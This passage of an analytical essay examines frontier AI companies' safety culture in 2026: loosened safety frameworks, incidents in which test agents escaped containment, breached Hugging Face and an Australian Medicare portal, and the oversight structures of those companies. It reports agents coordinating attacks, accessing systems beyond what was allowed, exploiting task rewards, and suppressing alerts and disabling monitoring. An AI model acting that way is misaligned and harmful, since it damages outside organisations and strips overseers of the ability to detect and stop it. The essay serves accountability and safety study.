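The February 2026 revision, version 3.0, was much larger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises a delay if all of its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

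In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

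In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only future ones. For example, the company now only recommends protection against model theft by hostile states. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused development, so they think the public lost less than the headlines suggested.

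### Missing explanations

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or vaguer without clear justification. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it might do so. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils with a role in governance, but the new version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The new version also omits a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, from the threshold for models that accelerate AI research. OpenAI had promised a dedicated effort to identify new kinds of risk, but Stelling and colleagues no longer found that promise in its framework.

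Without a change log that gives reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came with extensive public reasoning, as evidence that companies can explain their changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also keeps dated records of goals the company has completed or changed. But Anthropic's policy log links to a marked-up comparison only for each of the three smaller revisions that followed version 3.0, and not for version 3.0 itself, where readers would need one most.

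Only two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks in time for a detailed before-and-after comparison, which is too few to show how common loosening is. A company might also simplify its public document while its staff work as carefully as before. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which could give companies a legal reason to write "may" instead of "will" in their commitments.

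Anthropic has a separate document for meeting legal requirements. Nathan Calvin complains that it contains no binding rules on models used inside the company, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy had always contained an exception for the behaviour of other developers, and the exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 replaced strong default safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if rivals were careless, with weaker ones that it strengthens if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

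Other companies also judge a model's danger by comparing it with other models. Google DeepMind assesses some capabilities relative to widely available models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a threat, so a similar model from a competitor could keep Meta's model below it.

Rules that limit a model's risk relative to models already available can let risk rise across the industry while every company complies. Suppose several developers take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 10 per cent more risk than the riskiest model already available. After ten releases, the newest model carries 2.6 times the original risk, although no developer has exceeded its limit. If they all compared their models with the original model instead, the tenth release could carry only 10 per cent more risk. Comparing each model with the most recent ones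 repeats NASA's error of comparing each flight with the last.

There is still a serious case for tying safety commitments to what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Comparisons can also raise standards. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk others already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

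### When revision is learning

A rule that a company writes before it has evidence may be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. By 2024 the company had concluded that the level of ability it had specified did not justify the extra safeguards, and it changed the rule to require further testing instead. Keeping the old rule would have taken staff away from more serious risks.

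Biological risk turned out to be hard to measure. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

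A strict rule can make a company less honest. If crossing a threshold forces an expensive pause, managers have a reason to decide that the model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for a company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it will not honour. Their argument is persuasive, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on the new promises, which may also become inconvenient. Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic lost some people's trust by letting them believe the original pledge was binding.

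### Telling learning from loosening

Feynman observed that people can find logical arguments for loosening a rule, so a company's plausible explanation for loosening one is not enough to show that it has learned something. Four questions help to judge whether it has.

**Did the change come before or after the company reached the threshold?** Anthropic wrote that it was changing its policy before it reached the higher levels, which is better than changing it afterwards. But it was already close to one threshold. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 of the policy removed both that threshold and the obligation, and kept a higher threshold based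 on AI doubling the pace of progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the higher threshold too, based on what it expected from future models. It can be hard to establish exactly when a company crosses such a threshold. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had calculated from Anthropic's private August risk report that progress had already accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it once recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

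Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. At Google DeepMind, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates, but outsiders cannot tell from this wording whether anyone independent of the launch could have objected.

Evidence that a danger is smaller than expected is a reason to relax a safeguard, but evidence that the safeguard is expensive is at most a reason to seek regulation. Anthropic cited the first kind of evidence when it changed its rule on self-copying in 2024. It justified Version 3.0 mainly by pointing to competition, while acknowledging that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. This fits Rasmussen's model better than Vaughan's, because Anthropic openly chose to move its standard,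 while NASA did not notice that its own had moved.

Some of Anthropic's requirements have become stricter. Version 3.0 requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. These are improvements, but they concern disclosure, whereas the pledge to pause restricted what Anthropic could do. For xAI and Google DeepMind, Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered the companies' scores, so their comparison does not show whether other requirements became stricter.

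A company's conduct can also become stricter while its written commitments stay loose. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next major model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down and for legislation that would apply to every developer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

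The postponement is good evidence that Anthropic can act cautiously without a binding pledge, and it meant losing time in an industry where a few months separate the leading companies. But Anthropic's leaders chose to postpone, and the current policy did not require them to. If caution depends on who is in charge, the safety culture is still immature in that respect, however careful the present leaders are.

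## Incidents during model testing in 2026

In 2026, models from several frontier developers got into other organisations' computer systems during tests or training. OpenAI and Anthropic took between a week and about three months to notice. These incidents are unusually good evidence about safety culture because published records show who saw the early signs and what they did next.

The models were working as *agents*, which use software tools and carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. For the cybersecurity tests, the developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most a model could do. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it leaves the test environment as the main protection for people outside the test.

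### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the main attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The company had caught and contained it and knew that an AI agent was responsible, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

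On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence of its own role only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, while investigating an alarm in its own systems. It informed Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

OpenAI had relied on blocking the agents' direct access to the internet, but they could still use shared internal services, some of which had outside connections. OpenAI had also meant the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

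OpenAI supervised its research tests only lightly, although the risk was high. It already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on agents that helped its staff write code, and less on research tests. The company estimates that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI presents this finding as reassurance for customers. It does offer that, but it also means that the company had protected its products much better than its research tests.

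The test encouraged cheating because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI examined this problem only after the breach, when it also discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs for the main model involved.

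### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table is based on the company's own timeline.

| Date | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
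| 5 July | After a shared service failed, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The staff who noticed the problem did not hide it, so the organisation was not pathological in Westrum's sense. But what they knew did not reach the people who could have combined it. In an invented example, the chance of a serious breach is 1 in 100 before any warning, and each of three independent warnings is three times as likely if a breach is coming. Someone who sees one warning should raise the estimate to about 3 per cent, and might reasonably let the test continue. Someone who sees all three should raise it to about 21 per cent. Several people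 can therefore each make a defensible decision while the company as a whole makes a bad one.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders had found evidence that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service within two days and reported the flaw to the software's vendor. The next day, agents reached the internet again by a different route. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it found but had not understood what the agents were doing together or why they kept attacking the service.

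OpenAI was also slow to stop the test on 19 July. Between the first alarm and the first attempt to stop the test, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

Nearly everything known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, but OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, and their remit excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could explain the agents' behaviour in detail, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue in June, what pressure the staff were under or whether anyone objected.

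METR has since called for independent root cause investigations in which outsiders could interview staff as well as rerun the models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* wanted access and editorial independence like the NTSB's. The NTSB had such access when it investigated the Tempe crash, and its report covered staffing, supervision and discipline at Uber as well as the car's software.

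### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The tests ran in an outside organisation's environment where someone had left internet access on by mistake, so the models did not have to escape. Anthropic found the incidents after reading about OpenAI's. It began reviewing test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found that the earliest dated from April, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.

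Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The instructions to Claude also falsely stated that it had no internet access, which Anthropic thinks may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real. In one case, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real website.

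Anthropic was not watching these tests closely enough to notice the incidents. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for the rest it generally checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company admits that its security work in the spring had overlooked tests in general and outside organisations' tests "above all". Casar argues in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. The letter is adversarial, but the incidents went undetected for three months, which supports the argument.

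When an outside organisation tests a model, it controls the environment, while the developer knows more about what the model can do. Each may assume that the other has checked whether the model is safe to run in that environment. Anthropic now asks all organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the environment is isolated before every test, confirm that the tasks can be solved, state what is off limits and monitor the model throughout. These conditions are sensible, and Anthropic could have set most of them before the first test.

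Anthropic also writes that its internal security was not a contributing factor. This is true in the narrow sense that the models did not break out of Anthropic's own systems. But in the same post, Anthropic describes the incidents as partly a failure of operational security, and it was responsible for deciding who could test its models and under what conditions.

Better isolation would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic therefore had a problem with the model's behaviour as well as with the test environment. It later acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

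From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Like the testing incidents, this lapse occurred outside the public product, where staff may have been less likely to look for it. Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report.

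Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. OpenAI took almost two months to record the incident and then another month to tell the government.

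Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
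| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

The first 54 days reflect poor detection. OpenAI found the breach through a review of billions of past agent runs, so it had kept the evidence but nobody had looked at it. The next 29 days reveal more about culture, because OpenAI knew about the breach by then. The portal had a weakness that a criminal could also have used, and the agency could not repair it without knowing that it existed.

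OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email was sent. Some of the nine-day delay was the government's fault, but a message to a senior official would probably have shortened it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI's caution is understandable, since its first account of an incident might be wrong, but it could have said so in an early warning. The agency could then have started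 its own checks.

OpenAI had acted faster in July. It told the maker of the compromised software about the flaw one day after responders found the damage, and told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the attack. It published its long technical report on the Hugging Face breach two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. OpenAI may have acted faster in July because it had an established routine for reporting software flaws and Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Nobody in Australia was asking questions, and Kwon agreed that the breach there might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

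The case resembles Cruise's failure to tell regulators that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian, although OpenAI volunteered information that the Australian government did not have. OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. By then, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had interacted improperly with other Australian services, including a health reporting system in Victoria.

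### Repairs after the incidents

A company can respond to an incident by fixing the fault that caused it or by changing the process that let the fault go unnoticed. Fixing the fault is necessary, but it protects mainly against a repeat of the same incident. For example, OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service, but agents escaped again two days later.

| Response | Company | Type of repair |
|---|---|---|
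| Closed known weaknesses in the shared service | OpenAI | Corrects the fault |
| Shut down the research model behind most of the attack and stopped training it | OpenAI | Corrects the fault |
| Isolated test environments more strictly | Both | Corrects the fault, and may contain faults nobody has found |
| Paused some tests or other work on models | Both | Gives staff time for other repairs |
| Extended automated monitoring to more training and tests | Both | Changes the process |
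| Set conditions for outside testers | Anthropic | Changes the process |
| Began to define who must respond to misbehaving models and who can stop them | OpenAI | Changes the process |
| Published reports on what went wrong | Both | Changes the process if others act on the lessons |

The pauses disrupted enough work to be taken seriously. OpenAI stopped all training of the research model on 25 July and was still holding back some work on other models a month later. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. But a reactive culture could also produce a pause after a public embarrassment, just as it could have produced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the changes staff make before resuming work matter more.

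OpenAI's most promising change is that it now expects the teams on call to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

The rule still depends on what people accept as a false alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Monitoring also has technical limits. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents (Axios,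 2026, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. This effort began in April, about three months before Anthropic discovered the incidents, so it was not a response to them. The company had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The reassignment is therefore better evidence of a proactive culture than anything Anthropic did in August, although the company overlooked the outside tests where the incidents occurred.

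### Hindsight

Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known, affects anyone who reads a list of missed warnings. As with Challenger, the list leaves out any warnings that were not followed by an incident. If the agents had given up on 8 July, few people would now criticise the decision to let the June test continue.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI accepts only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". One of the three outside investigators did not expect everything that happened, and titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

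These positions are easier to reconcile if the agents' escape and the attack that followed are considered separately. Hardly anyone predicted that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company. But OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission in May, so another escape was foreseeable by July. OpenAI did not need to predict the attack to act on that risk.

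Stopping one internal test on 27 June would have delayed some measurements, perhaps by days, and no customers were waiting for them. Because a pause would have done so little harm, staff could have justified one without thinking a breach likely. Criticism of the Medicare delay depends even less on hindsight, because OpenAI already knew what its agent had done when it waited another 29 days to tell the agency.

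### Immature or improving

There is strong evidence that safety culture was immature in mid-2026. The response to a warning depended on which employee happened to see it, and the main changes came after harm had occurred. News from outsiders also prompted much of the detection. Hugging Face caught the July attack before OpenAI recognised its own role, and Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. Bonta goes further and calls the breach the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The public record shows that OpenAI missed warnings, but it contains little direct evidence that staff ignored them for the sake of growth. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

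There is also a serious case that these cultures were improving. OpenAI published a timeline that made its own staff look bad and let outside researchers read more than a thousand transcripts. It also searched old logs, found incidents that the victims had not noticed, and has notified more than 100 organisations. Anthropic also looked for failures that nobody outside the company had accused it of. In April, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, and reinstated those only after repair. This conduct has some features of the reporting and learning culture that Reason described.

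Disclosure counts, like injury records, are a poor way to compare companies' safety, because a company that searches its logs will find more incidents than one that doesn't. But a company deserves less credit for disclosing incidents if it does so selectively. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over its agents but had publicly reported 27. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegation. Some of the cases not reported publicly may have been minor or still under investigation.

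OpenAI's handling of the next escape is better evidence of its safety culture than its promises are. The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitors reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI noticed this escape much faster than the one in July, when agents reached the internet eleven days before the alarm that led the company to discover it. It also stopped the run somewhat faster, but still took about four times as long as the 30 minutes it had set itself in August.

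## Authority to stop work and freedom to object

A safety warning prevents harm only if it reaches someone able and willing to stop the work. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint from *The New York Times*. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

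These two employees had seen the problem, knew whom to tell and were willing to speak, but the executives with the power to act put the schedule first. The emails are more direct evidence of commercial pressure than anything in OpenAI's own timeline of the breach. The newspaper saw the emails, but its account of what happened afterwards relies on unnamed staff. OpenAI replied that it takes concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. This does not answer the complaint, because the warning had already reached the top of the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats later criticised OpenAI for omitting these warnings from its August reply to an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar.

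### Where concerns disappear

Many concerns never reach an executive. An employee with no obvious channel for raising a worry may mention it only to a colleague. Someone who knows the channel may fear being fired or denied a promotion for using it. If the safety team reports to the head of product, its concerns go to the manager whose launch they would delay. Another manager might agree with the employee but have no authority to stop the launch. A team that is short of staff or computing power may be unable to test its suspicion, so the launch committee hears the concern without test results.

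Most serious concerns can fail to stop a launch even if each step in raising them usually succeeds. Suppose five things must happen: an employee must find a channel, dare to use it, get the resources to gather evidence, and reach a manager with no stake in the launch, and that manager must have the power to stop it. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, only 33 per cent of serious concerns will stop a launch (0.8⁵). Making one step perfect raises the figure to 41 per cent, so if a company opened an anonymous hotline and changed nothing else, most serious concerns would still fail to stop a launch. In practice, the steps also affect one another, because employees who see a colleague's concern have no effect are less likely to raise their own.

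Giving the safety team a veto would remove the last obstacle to stopping work, but the team might block too much, because its staff do not lose a bonus when a launch is late. A compromise is to let them pause the work until a more senior group has heard the evidence. The launch team then has to explain why the work should go ahead, and the delay is short if the safety team is wrong. The senior group has to include people who do not gain from the launch, or it will lift every pause.

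### Taking risks, checking them and auditing both

Banks and many other large companies try to prevent these conflicts by separating three jobs. The staff who take risks, such as traders or the engineers who train an AI model, manage those risks from day to day. A risk department with its own leadership checks their work. Auditors examine both groups and report to the board. Managers often call this arrangement the *three lines model*.

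The auditors are necessary because checkers can fail too, as Uber's supervisors did when they didn't watch most of the footage of their operators. An auditor who asked how much of it they had watched could have found the weakness before a crash.

The European Union applies the same idea to AI in its *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for *systemic risks*, the large-scale dangers from the most capable models, into four roles. The EU will presume that a company has fulfilled the measure if it assigns these roles as follows.

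| Role | Who holds it | What the role involves |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, and managers below them | Managing the risks of their own work and responding to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or product development | Assessing the risks and checking how the owners manage them |
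| Assurance | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside auditors where appropriate | Telling the board whether the other arrangements are adequate |

Making research and product executives the owners of risks stops them from treating safety as another department's problem. A separate executive monitors those risks because the owners have reasons to underestimate them. Small and medium-sized companies still need someone at executive level to monitor risk, but the Code does not require that person to be independent of research and product work.

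Measure 8.2 requires the board to make sure that everyone with one of these roles has enough staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Even a well-funded safety team cannot assess a new training run if nobody tells it about the run. But the Code requires only "appropriate" resources and sets no minimum, so a company and its safety team could disagree about whether the company had complied.

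Neither measure gives the independent executive a veto. Under another part of the Code, the company must define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and use that to decide whether to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this prevents companies from changing their tolerance just before a launch. However, companies choose the level themselves. If the criteria are precise, the risk executive can point to the one that a model fails; otherwise, her influence will depend on how much the chief executive respects her judgement.

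### How three developers divide the work

In July 2026, OpenAI put its research and safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was important to integrate safety with the development of new models and to give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places the change in a long line of safety departures and closed teams.

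Chen's argument has some merit. A separate safety team may not see a model until training is finished and changes are expensive, whereas a safety researcher who works with the training team can object to a risky design in its first week. But under the Code, this is an owner's work, and the company still needs a checker. Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety, so she cannot be the independent executive whom Measure 8.1 describes.

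OpenAI might instead meet the standard through its head of preparedness, hired earlier in 2026 to deal with severe risks, if the post is senior enough and separate from research. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Code also allows companies to comply in other ways, so failing to match the table is not a breach in itself.

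The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how research and safety can conflict. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Glaese wanted to keep outside investigators from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that the evaluator METR would get too little access. Both concerns were legitimate. If separate executives ran research and safety, someone more senior would have to hear both sides, but an executive in charge of both may settle the matter alone.

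OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which gained authority in 2024 to delay launches until the company has dealt with safety concerns. This is close to a veto, and the committee's members do not run research or products. But they are not at the company every day, so they can stop only what they hear about. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the reorganisation at least shows that OpenAI can still stop a launch under the merged structure.

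Anthropic's clearest advantage is in assurance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews, and Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would also give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. Employees should share information with METR staff, except in categories, such as model architecture, that Anthropic considers likely to leak. An evaluator with this access can notice problems that the company did not think to report. OpenAI ran a similar pilot with METR and Redwood Research, although METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Authority over Anthropic's safety policy is less independent, because the trust cannot veto changes to the policy.

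Google DeepMind is harder to assess because its safety framework no longer names the councils involved in governance. As part of Google, it may have access to experienced auditors and risk managers, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether the people who check a model are independent of those who built it.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's best-known attempt to guarantee resources for safety work was its Superalignment team, created in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. Later accounts often describe this as 20 per cent of the company's total computing power, which would be a much larger commitment. If the total grew tenfold, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would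 be only 2 per cent of the new total.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities for some time. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 per cent of its computing power it had promised them.

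Leike was well placed to know how much computing power his team received, but he was also a party to the dispute over it, and heads of research teams commonly want more. The promise covered four years, so OpenAI could in principle have kept it by providing most of the computing power later. Records of what the team requested and received would settle the matter. The more basic problem was that OpenAI made a prominent promise without publishing a schedule, so outsiders could not tell whether it was on track.

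OpenAI closed the team in the week the two leaders left and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, said that by August only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI remained at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*.

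Chen gave nearly the same reason for the 2026 reorganisation. Integration may well have helped some researchers influence the models more directly, but it also removed a team that had a known leader and a stated budget. When a company spreads safety work across many groups, outsiders, and perhaps its own board, have more trouble noticing that the resources have shrunk.

### Paying for silence

Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees also had a strong financial reason not to describe what they had seen. Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

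Agreements that bar former employees from criticising a company harm the people who sign them. They also make the amount of public criticism a less reliable sign of conditions inside the company. Someone who found few former OpenAI employees criticising it in 2023 could not have told whether the others were content or bound by contract. An increase in public criticism since 2024 does not prove that conditions became worse, because more people have been free to speak.

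In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help. Those laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise them with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

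Lawmakers have since tried to fill the gap. The table compares two sets of rules in force, a commitment in the EU's voluntary Code, and a bill before the US Congress.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
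| EU whistleblower directive, as applied by the AI Act | Employees, former employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Measure 8.3 of the EU Code | People with information from work they did for the company | Systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a specific danger |

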